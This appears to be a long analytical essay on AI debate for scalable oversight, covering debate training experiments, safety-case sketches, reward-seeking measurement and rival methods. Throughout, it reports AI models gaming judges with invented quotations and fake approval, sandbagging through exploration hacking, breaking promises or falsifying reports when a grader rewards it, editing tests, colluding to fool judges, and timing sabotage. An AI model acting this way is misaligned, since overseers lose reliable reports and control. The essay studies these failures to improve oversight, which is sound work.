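MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of them and 10 of the wrong ones is 83% accurate, with an MCC of 0.58. If the proposer then learns to fool the judge, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 74%, but the MCC halves to 0.29.

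Under RLAIF, the MCC and the proposer's accuracy both fell while the reward rose, a combination that is hard to explain except as exploitation of the judge. A falling MCC alone wouldn't prove exploitation, because a proposer's remaining mistakes may become harder to spot as it improves.

In one transcript, the judge accepted a wrong answer to a counting problem. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. A colleague knows only that letter 8 was typed before lunch and must work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters, so the right answer is 704. The proposer padded its solution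 with invented approval from the critic and the judge. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### How much debate gained

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a fallible judge and 77.3% for an answer key, so it closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. This share is fragile because it is a ratio of two small differences. By the researchers' own interval, debate's peak could be as low as 73.7%, which would reduce the share to 23%. That interval is also too narrow, because its calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. In addition, the 77.3% ceiling comes from a single run.

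Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. With further training, accuracy declined under RLAIF but levelled off under debate, where the judge's MCC also held up for much longer. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that peaks at a similar accuracy and then declines.

The proposer changed more slowly under debate than under RLAIF, which complicates this result. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its RLAIF value, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training could delay hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. The higher peak suggests that the critic did contribute, though smaller updates alone can sometimes produce a better model. An RLAIF run with the same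 low learning rate and half the data would show whether slower training explains the result, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one.

Even so, this is the best evidence for prediction 5 so far. The proposer chose its own answers, and training it to win made those answers more accurate than training it to please the judge alone. The prediction failed for the critic. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would end up telling the truth, but this critic often conceded early in training and hardly ever did later. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

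The critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solution, because training rewarded rejections in both cases.

In an accompanying article, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, because they discard it after training. They compare it to a defence attorney, who must argue the client's case regardless of guilt. But this leaves the programme's core claim largely untested on the critic's side, because nobody in the main experiment replied to the critic to refute its lies.

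### Weaker judges and misleading prompts

Kenton's team also ran a version in which the proposer could reply. They expected the extra turn to help the judge more if it couldn't solve the problems itself and so relied more on the debate. To test this, they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than fifty words.

The weakened judge was easiest to hack without a critic, harder to hack with one, and hardest when the proposer could also reply. The proposer's accuracy rose in the same order, and with the reply it came close to the accuracy reached with the stronger judge and a critique alone. With the stronger judge, the reply had shown no benefit in preliminary runs.

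This is the first real support for prediction 4, that extra rounds help, from an experiment that trained language models by debate with a fixed judge. It also counts as a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, since the researchers explained why weaker judges should benefit more and then confirmed that they did. The extra turn improved the verdicts but didn't make the debate more honest. In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer answered in bold type and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

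In another test, the team prompted the proposer to give a wrong but convincing answer and, in some runs, prompted the critic to steer the judge to the wrong verdict. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to roughly its usual peak. The proposer learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, but the proposer's accuracy still recovered.

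Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a disposition the model learned in earlier training. Less reassuringly, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that models told to underperform on some topics recovered more slowly when the debates were longer.

### What didn't work

The team tried simpler ways to protect the judge. They asked it to choose the better of two solutions to the same problem, hoping that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a false one. The proposer hacked this version faster than ordinary RLAIF, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. The team also made the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

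A more capable judge may not be enough either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with judges that reason before scoring produces better models than training with judges that don't. But given enough training, a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

The most troubling side experiment by Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Either way, the result is a problem for a method that relies on truth being persuasive, and it may help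 explain why debate stopped well short of the RLVR ceiling.

### Is the word limit an excuse?

Debate did not work in this setting until the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long answers by writing more and more, and won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect, because a proposer that loses whatever it writes can learn nothing from its reward. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training probably leads the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

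The word limit fits the programme's original plan reasonably well, and Lakatos treats a poor fit as one sign that a change is ad hoc. The 2018 game already consisted of short statements, and Khan's team also limited the length of speeches, though neither did so to stop a critic from overwhelming the judge. The diagnosis behind the limit could also have been wrong, since shorter critiques would not have restored the balance if the critic had been winning for some reason other than length.

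The results were also similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A short critique can be enough in mathematics. In one late debate with a limit of 100 words, the proposer had found a minimum by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic correctly pointed out that at the proposer's value the equation has only one real root, and the judge rejected the solution.

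However, the team chose the limit using the same judge and the same kind of problem that they then used to report success. Held-out validation problems guard against memorised answers, but they don't show that the limit would work with a different judge or on a different task. The limit also addresses only length, and within its hundred words the critic still used bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

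So the word limit is ordinary engineering, but it isn't yet evidence that the programme is progressing. It would become an excuse if every new judge or subject needed a new restriction that researchers found only after a failure. The researchers who ran the MATH experiment raised this possibility about their own results. They could penalise critiques that the proposer shows to be spurious, or have both sides write their final statements simultaneously, but they couldn't say whether such repairs would produce a robust protocol or whether each would only expose a subtler failure.

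Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, which forces the proposer to produce a solution that can survive any attack, so the imbalance is partly deliberate. But they write that the hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and they list the limit as a drawback to remove because it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Carro and colleagues likewise describe the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

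Both groups found that critics hack judges, and both blame the rules of the game. They disagree about how much results from a patched game prove. For now, the worry that each patch will be followed by a new exploit is the better guide, because in the tasks that most need debate, an error may take more than 150 words to explain. A fair test would set the rules in advance and then apply them to code, with a judge from another developer.

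*RLAC* (2025) describes an alternative that doesn't rely on brevity. A critic names one requirement that the generator's output probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks only that requirement. The result trains both the generator and the critic. The critic gains nothing from capitals or emphatic language, because only a failed check counts in its favour. This is close to debate's original idea of narrowing a dispute to one point that somebody can settle, but it works only if the validator is reliable.

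### What the training costs

Debate training requires more resources than RLAIF. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment it took more steps to reach its peak, partly because the learning rate was lower and partly because the critic used half of each batch. A single set of weights has to learn two roles, which may interfere with each other. Separate models would avoid this but take twice the memory. The team also mention that debate makes the software more complicated and the training harder to manage. The finished model needs no extra resources to run, because the critic is used only in training.

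Smaller experiments are affordable, but the costs add up. One run of 100 steps in the MATH experiment cost about $250, so running four versions three times each would cost about $3,000. Guan and Hou needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to train their eight-billion-parameter models for 120 steps. Even imitation is expensive. Arcadia Alignment put the cost of its method, with rebuttals, at about $500 per problem, and each further turn multiplies the number of model calls. The method is therefore poorly suited to studying long debates, which in theory should offer the greatest benefits.

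### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, selection only | Qwen3.6-35B | A critic helps, a stronger critic makes no measurable difference |
| MATH experiment | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers improve, verdicts get worse |
| Guan and Hou | Llama models, 1B to 8B | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Almost no learning |
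| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Answers improve and stay better, verdicts hold up |

Guan and Hou's result is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because their models were too weak for debate, which is also harder than simple criticism.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast between the MATH experiment and Google DeepMind's mainly to saturation. Before training began, the Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge most solutions, so the other group had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave any room for improvement. Saturation would encourage spurious critiques, because a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few honest ways to win.

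But saturation can't be the whole explanation. Kenton's critic also hacked the judge, on harder problems, until the team limited its words. In the MATH experiment, a turn could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The word limit may explain as much of the difference as the choice of problems does. Repeating the MATH experiment with 100-word critiques would show which matters more, and would cost only about $250 a run.

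Weaker judges have more to gain from debate but are also easier for a debater to exploit. In the MATH experiment, debate was nearly redundant when the judge was as capable as the debaters. With the weak judge, debate had an advantage over training without a critic, but the judge was also misled by the critic's rhetoric sooner. Google DeepMind's weakened judge was likewise easier to fool and gained more from an extra turn.

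The sharpest conflict is over whether the critic needs training. Arcadia found that a fixed critic did as well as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues say the critic must be trained alongside the proposer, because in preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF. The results could differ because Arcadia selected answers one problem at a time, while Kenton's team trained the proposer. When Kenton's team trained on only a fifth of their problems, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did, presumably because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question. Over a long training run, a proposer can find a trick that defeats a fixed critic on every problem, and experiments that only select answers can't reveal this.

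That explanation is plausible, but Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the runs with a fixed critic, and Arcadia's result is a null finding on 28 problems. The evidence is therefore still thin on whether an opponent that learns is better than one that doesn't, which is close to the central question about debate. An experiment would answer it by training one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, with the same word limit and learning rate, and continuing well past the point where RLAIF begins to fail.

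## From winning debates to trustworthy systems

A developer who trained a model by debate and saw its answers improve would still have to show that the model was safe to use. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised safety cases or similar documents for models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds.

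The most detailed attempt to build a safety case on debate comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove, including many things that nobody can prove yet. Earlier sketches, which some of the same researchers helped to write, argued that a system was unable to do serious harm, or that outside controls would stop it. This one assumes that the system could do serious harm and argues that it won't.

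### An argument in four claims

Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. Developers send it a question about AI research, and it works for about 12 hours in an offline data centre, doing what would take a person a week or two. It sends back a paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, because an agent with aims of its own might fake data or hide a bug. The argument that it won't has four key claims:

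1. Training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither side could gain much from any other strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of at most ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

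Each claim relies on the one before. Skill at debate is evidence that a system is trustworthy only if the game rewards correct answers. A low error rate in training means little if the rate rises afterwards. Even if the rate stays low, it is still too high when a single mistake could be disastrous.

The first claim is hard to establish. Developers can see when training has levelled off, but that shows only that it has stopped producing small improvements. There might still be a much better strategy that training never reached.

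For the second claim, there is no answer key for superhuman answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate each endpoint. M would take far too many resources to run. A developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and show that M is nearly always right, which depends on the judges.

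The third claim relies on continued training. Every answer the agent gives in use is debated, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. The fourth claim relies on a low-stakes setting, where serious harm would require many bad actions.

Buhl and colleagues give a rough formula for the last two claims. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, ε′ the error rate, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most about ρk√T + ρε′T, ignoring constants. Per decision, the first term shrinks as the model keeps learning, but the second stays at ρε′. With an error rate of 1%, the second term is $1 per decision if the worst mistake costs $100, and $10 million if it costs $1 billion. So debate with a small error rate may be good enough where the worst mistake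 costs $100 but useless where it costs $1 billion.

They call one step "mostly a hunch", leave its evidence box blank, and conclude that current techniques don't make the argument strong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) argues that alignment researchers' sketches also need more of the methods that other safety-critical fields have developed.

### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap left by obfuscated arguments has narrowed the most, at least in theory. Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate before it was published. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the published result as giving conditions under which recursive debate remains sound, and the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee. Both protocols require stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues also note that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again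 use one word in two senses, as in the melting iceberg example. They hope that someone will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

There has been less progress on exploration. A model learns only from what it tries, so it could avoid being trained in some behaviour by never producing it. For instance, a critic might withhold a good objection to keep people from learning about it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and the first claim requires a guarantee that it isn't happening. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately fine-tuned to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, though simple forms of this were detectable.

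That gives researchers something to test detectors on, but it isn't a guarantee. A commenter on UK AISI's forum post of the sketch doubted that a full guarantee would be any easier than alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but that it would never produce by chance. A method that reliably made the model reveal the password could extract any checkable knowledge the model had, which is most of what alignment researchers want. This is a convincing objection to a universal guarantee, but the same commenter thought that ordinary methods could handle some cases at some levels of capability, and that may be enough for a slightly superhuman agent.

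The sketch also depends on human judges not making large systematic errors, because only random errors should average out over training. People are too slow to judge every debate, so a model has to imitate them, and that model must avoid large systematic errors too. The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues is encouraging about the human judges, whose verdicts improved after debates. But several models responded differently to the same transcripts, and some got worse. Nobody had trained those models to imitate human judges, so better imitations may be possible, but a developer can't assume that a capable model will react to an argument as a person would.

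Another commenter pointed out that judges may also face questions unlike any they have considered before. Irving, a co-author of the sketch, replied that the team was looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions people usually get right. He accepted that this would make debate uncompetitive if the most important questions led to such debates.

There is very little evidence about training that continues while a system is in use. In Google DeepMind's experiment, accuracy held up long after its peak, which is encouraging, but all the problems were competition mathematics. An agent that does research for months will meet tasks its developers didn't foresee.

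The low-stakes assumption may be the weakest part of the case, as one of the case's authors agreed in the forum discussion. One reason is that a low average error rate doesn't rule out many errors in a single run. Suppose each run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent then makes ten errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, 50 in a single run will practically never happen. But an agent that could choose when to err might behave perfectly in four runs and take 50 bad actions in the fifth, with the same 1% average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre partly to prevent coordination between runs, but they concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, not just on the average.

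The company also has to follow its own rules. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a different safety case, but one of its objections applies here too. The reviewers argued that Google DeepMind had asserted, without demonstrating, that human oversight of its AI systems would be as good as its oversight of employees. They expected pressure for productivity to weaken that oversight, and AI systems to produce more than people could review. Similarly, a team with a deadline might connect a data centre that the safety case assumes will stay offline.

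### How the aim has changed

The 2025 sketch asks less of debate than the 2018 proposal did, and Google DeepMind's 2026 account asks less again.

| | 2018 proposal | 2025 sketch | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A person, or a model trained to predict people's verdicts | A model that simulates human judgement | A less capable model |
| Opponent | Free to agree, ideally honest | Honest at equilibrium | Argues against every solution and may lie |
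| Main aim | Honest answers far beyond the judge's own ability | Mostly correct answers, as one part of a safety case | Less reward hacking during training |

Irving and colleagues wanted AI systems to learn complex human goals and preferences. Even in 2018 they expected to need other methods as well, because debate wasn't meant to make a model behave well in unfamiliar conditions.

By 2025 honesty had become one step in a longer argument. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their agent doesn't handle questions that involve value judgements. These restrictions make the argument more manageable but leave out much of what debate was originally for.

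In the article accompanying their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to judge the training of the next, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for a person to check quickly. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. The critic would be allowed to lie because it is used only in training.

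Kenton and colleagues see the main benefit as preventing emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for one kind of cheating starts to misbehave more widely. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If training keeps rewarding this, the agent may come to act as though the end justifies the means. A critic that points out the edited tests could stop the reward. Kenton and colleagues say explicitly that they don't see training on special honesty or anti-deception tasks as the main benefit.

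Not everyone has changed course. The theorists who worked on debate in 2026 still counted how many human judgements a protocol needs.

### A retreat, or a claim that can fail?

The change can reasonably be called a retreat. The 2018 paper lists as an advantage that nobody is rewarded for fooling the judge, but the 2026 critic is rewarded for doing so when a solution is correct. Irving and colleagues left it to experiment to settle whether people can judge superhuman arguments, and that question has largely dropped out of the training work. A researcher who says that the critic may lie also no longer has to count its lies as a failure of prediction 5, that training to win makes answers truer.

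Kenton and colleagues go on to describe the critic's bluster as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work, so that last move isn't monster-barring. The idea of using model judges also dates back to 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed that a model trained on human verdicts should judge most debates. The bigger change is that the 2026 judge was an ordinary chatbot that nobody had trained on human verdicts about debates.

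The newer claim is also much easier to test. In 2018, nobody could have said what result would disprove the claim that debate produces honest information far beyond the judge's abilities. Kenton and colleagues could measure whether the judge's verdicts stayed accurate, and their method failed when the critic had no word limit. Developers can also measure, before any debate, whether a critic has the usable advantage that Elasky and colleagues describe. A research programme that produces testable claims like these is making more progress than one in which researchers only restate their original hope.

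However, a narrower aim needs its own evidence. Kenton's team showed that debate reduced reward hacking in mathematics. They didn't show that the resulting model behaved better on other tasks, and they left the connection with scheming and deception to future work. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a critic and one without, on tasks where cheating sometimes increases the reward, and compare them on unrelated tasks. If the copy trained with a critic behaved no better, the main benefit claimed for debate in 2026 would be in serious doubt.

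For now, the change looks more like progress than retreat for training. But it doesn't support the programme's core claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the new aim could be met even if that claim were false. Meeting it requires only a critic whose objections, honest or not, weaken wrong answers more than right ones.

### Learning what the judge rewards

Even if debate worked so well that the judge always rewarded the truth, training might produce either a model that aims to give true answers or one that works out what the judge rewards and supplies it. Both would behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so training could not favour the first.

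Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. A reward-seeker, in their terms, is a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

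R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other was essential because, in earlier trials with only one, models assumed that any other authority probably wanted the same thing.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise.

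| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and dishonest when it believed otherwise. The pattern also appeared in a second task, which involved falsifying reports. On harmless coding style choices, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while other authorities' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little.

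This evidence comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the size of the increase varied between tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to get working. But it correctly identified the loyalties the researchers had planted in most of their test models. The researchers also looked for other explanations of the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate.

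The study shows that strong reinforcement learning can produce reward-seekers. It doesn't show that debate does, because o3 wasn't trained by debate, but debate is also reinforcement learning, with a more elaborate grader.

Debate's supporters can partly answer that if rewarded cheating strengthens reward-seeking, a method that reduces reward hacking may weaken it. Højmark's team also tested a model that other researchers had trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the effect was much smaller in a second model, whose shift rose from 2 points to 15. Better grading also can't remove the basic difficulty, because a reward-seeker that judges its grader correctly does nothing that training would penalise.

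The AISI sketch handles this better than Google DeepMind's plan does. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that the model isn't passing up reward, whatever its reason for answering correctly. A thorough reward-seeker would meet that requirement, and the debates continue while the model is in use. However, grading must never lapse, and the model must never come to believe that it has lapsed or find a way to control it. Kenton and colleagues discard the critic when training ends. If their model has learned to give the answers a judge will reward, we can't predict how it will behave without one.

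Researchers could settle part of this by measuring reward-seeking at several points in a debate training run and in a matching run without a critic. A slower rise under debate would be good evidence for the 2026 aim. In the existing test, debate training overrode a prompt to give wrong answers. That result can't replace this comparison, because a reward-seeker would also stop following such a prompt.

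### Debaters who cooperate

Debate also fails if the two sides stop opposing each other. Engels and colleagues note that their experiments assume genuine opposition and that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this. Suppose a critic gets a reward of 0.2 for keeping quiet about a flaw and 0.8 for exposing it. Each time the critic tries exposing the flaw, training makes it more likely to do so again, and the agreement to keep quiet breaks down.

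This works only if the critic tries it. A critic determined to protect its partner might never do so, leaving training nothing to reinforce. One of the sketch's authors made much the same point in the forum discussion, arguing that evidence that neither debater could gain by exploring further would also be evidence against collusion. So collusion adds no separate gap to the safety case, but it makes the missing exploration guarantee more important. The author was also worried about collusion with the judge, which the sketch barely addresses, and hoped that a much less capable judge couldn't collude.

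Kenton and colleagues start with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude and try to train them in a way that keeps collusion from developing. They accept that debate is much less reliable as a check on models that may already be misaligned, because those models could easily cooperate to fool the judge. A developer would therefore have to start debate training early, and would need other evidence that it had started early enough.

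### True statements and hidden aims

A model could also answer every question correctly and still pursue an aim of its own. Most questions have many correct and convincing answers, and a debater can choose which true facts to mention and how to order and emphasise them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol, in which Alice states probabilities. She can shift each probability by too little to affect the verdict, and over many rounds these shifts can convey a good deal of information about something the judge never asked. Holland, Zhu and Xue propose checking for persistent bias across rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

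The result is mathematical, and nobody has shown that trained debaters do this. It still exposes a weakness in defining honesty as giving correct answers. A research agent could report only true results and still steer a company towards the projects it preferred. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment among their open questions, and they warn that debates about whether a paper contains false claims may miss a paper that is true but misleading.

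Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them. That helps when the opponent notices the slant and has a reason to mention it, but two copies of one model may share a slant. Buhl and colleagues put more hope in combining debate with independent kinds of evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave and studies of its internal workings.

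## Rival methods and the research effort behind debate

According to Lakatos, a research programme usually survives its failures until a rival does better. Debate's rivals are other ways of rewarding a capable model accurately, or of detecting when its rewards have taught it something bad. A rival would replace debate if it covered the same tasks at least as well without using more computing power.

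### Where a program can check the answer

RLVR, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, is the strongest rival wherever it applies. In Google DeepMind's experiment, it produced more accurate answers than debate and needed neither a critic nor a judge. Li and colleagues call such rewards one of the core drivers of recent progress in AI. The rewards come from checking numerical answers, running tests on code, and verifying proofs by computer. A proof checker follows fixed rules, so bold type and capitals don't affect its results. It can also easily check long chains of necessary steps, which the newer debate protocols can't handle efficiently.

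These checks cover only what somebody has managed to write down. Li's team give the example of an agent doing social science research, which shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Few people would think to forbid this in the instructions, and it would be hard to write a program that detects it. Kenton and colleagues point out that even in mathematics, checking the final answer rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct result.

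RLVR competes with debate only on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, where researchers have no need for debate except in experiments. On tasks that can be partly checked this way, the two could work together. For example, tests could reward a coding agent for working code while a critic argued about whether the code was maintainable.

The boundary may move, though. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that AI companies keep extending training to less checkable tasks by buying and generating data. He thinks, but is not certain, that they also have models judge their own results. He expects this self-judging to break down eventually. If it doesn't, there will be much less need for debate.

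### A critic without a contest

The closest rival to debate uses a critic but does not have it compete with the proposer. A developer prompts an ordinary model to criticise each solution, shows the critique to the judge, and trains only the proposer. This requires one extra response per solution.

The best evidence for it comes from Arcadia Alignment, whose selection experiment found no clear benefit from a stronger critic. The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and also when the team replaced its deliberately hard problems with 30 chosen at random from those the model solved sometimes but not always.

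Arcadia compared debate with extra thinking and found that debate did better on programs and puzzles but worse on formal proofs. This is the closest anyone has come to a test at equal computing power. However, Arcadia matched the extra thinking only to the length of the longest debate transcript, while the debate method scored each solution against a pool of 50 critiques, so the total computing power was far from equal.

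In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Irving offers a reason to expect this. A Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits that work only against that opponent. He has noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weaker amateurs.

The analogy supports training the critic, but it applies equally to the judge, which debate leaves fixed. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward will find that source's flaws, however intelligent it is, unless something else prevents this. Two alternatives are to keep retraining the judge or to limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. They think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve, because it uses the model's own growing abilities to help the judge. That is a reasonable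 expectation, but the single-player alternatives they report testing, all of which failed, did not include these two.

Their main experiment didn't equalize compute either. Training the run without a critic for more steps wouldn't have made the comparison fair, because that run's accuracy was already falling. A better test would spend the critic's share of the compute on a larger judge or on more than eight votes per solution.

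### One model and a spot check

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally capable models, the right incentives for both, and one of them telling the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the second debater with cryptography. One of their protocols works like this:

1. The model carries out the whole task and records every question that calls for human judgement, along with the answer.
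2. It sends the checker a short digital fingerprint of the record, so that it can't alter the record later.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion.
4. The checker picks entries at random, the model reveals them, and people answer those questions themselves.

Suppose the conclusion would still hold if up to 5% of the recorded answers were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% of them must be wrong. The protocol checks 2/0.05 = 40 entries, so the chance of finding no errors in that case is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Three independent repetitions reduce this to about 0.2% and require 120 human answers in total, regardless of the record's size.

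This weakens one theoretical argument for having an opponent, which is that the classical single-prover theorems fail when human judgement is a black box, while the 2018 theorem about debate still holds. AISI's alignment team argued that any result relevant to AI safety must hold in that case. Other researchers have since proved that no single-prover method can work for every computation when judgement is a black box. Chen and colleagues' protocol handles only conclusions that tolerate some wrong answers, but the newest debate protocols also require conclusions much like these. AISI's own grant programme helped to fund the work.

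So far the rivalry is only theoretical, since Chen and colleagues ran no experiments. Their protocols require someone to specify the whole computation in advance, and the paper leaves open what to do when the checker doesn't know how the task should be done, which is the usual situation in scalable oversight. The authors say the next step is to find out which realistic tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols would be efficient in practice.

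### Weaker teachers and internal monitors

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and developers hope it will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. Their strong models usually outperformed the weaker models that supplied the labels but fell short of models trained on correct labels. The method is inexpensive and works on anything the weaker model can label, but it depends on the strong model generalising as intended.

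Irving is wary of assuming that good behaviour will generalise. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and better models may generalise better, as his interviewer suggested. Irving says he was already arguing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate proposal and now the head of Anthropic. Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew, which would make debate less necessary.

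The two methods can also be combined, with debates producing better labels for the strong model to learn from.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity complement debate because they address a different problem. A judge sees only what the debaters write, while a monitor might detect that a model is planning to mislead people with true statements. But a monitor that flags a problem doesn't establish whether a research plan is any good. Irving told 80,000 Hours that, at a rough guess, the leading AI companies plan to combine a lot of monitoring, perhaps including this kind, with scalable oversight and with training that shapes a model's character.

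Debaters could also act as monitors themselves. When the writer Zach Stein-Perlman asked what debate was for, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested, among other uses, having trained debaters examine suspicious actions. A sceptical commenter replied that the debaters might collude, and that debate wouldn't help to train a monitor because developers have to invent the dangerous examples and so already know the right labels. Shah's side answered that a general reasoner trained by debate might be less likely to rely on accidental features of invented examples, and that debate could identify the examples that aren't really dangerous. No results support either idea yet.

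| Method | Tasks covered | Extra cost | Equal-compute comparison with debate | Relation to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR and proof checkers | Whatever a program can check | Writing the checks | None, though RLVR won on the same problems | Competes where answers are checkable |
| Prompted critic | Same as debate | One critique per solution | Partial, matched by transcript length | Competes directly |
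| Single-prover proofs | Fully specified tasks that tolerate some errors | Cryptographic proof and spot checks | None, no experiments | Competes in theory |
| Weak-to-strong training | Whatever the weaker model can label | Little | None known | Could use labels from debates |
| Internal monitors | Misbehaviour on any task | Building and running the monitor | None known | Complements it |

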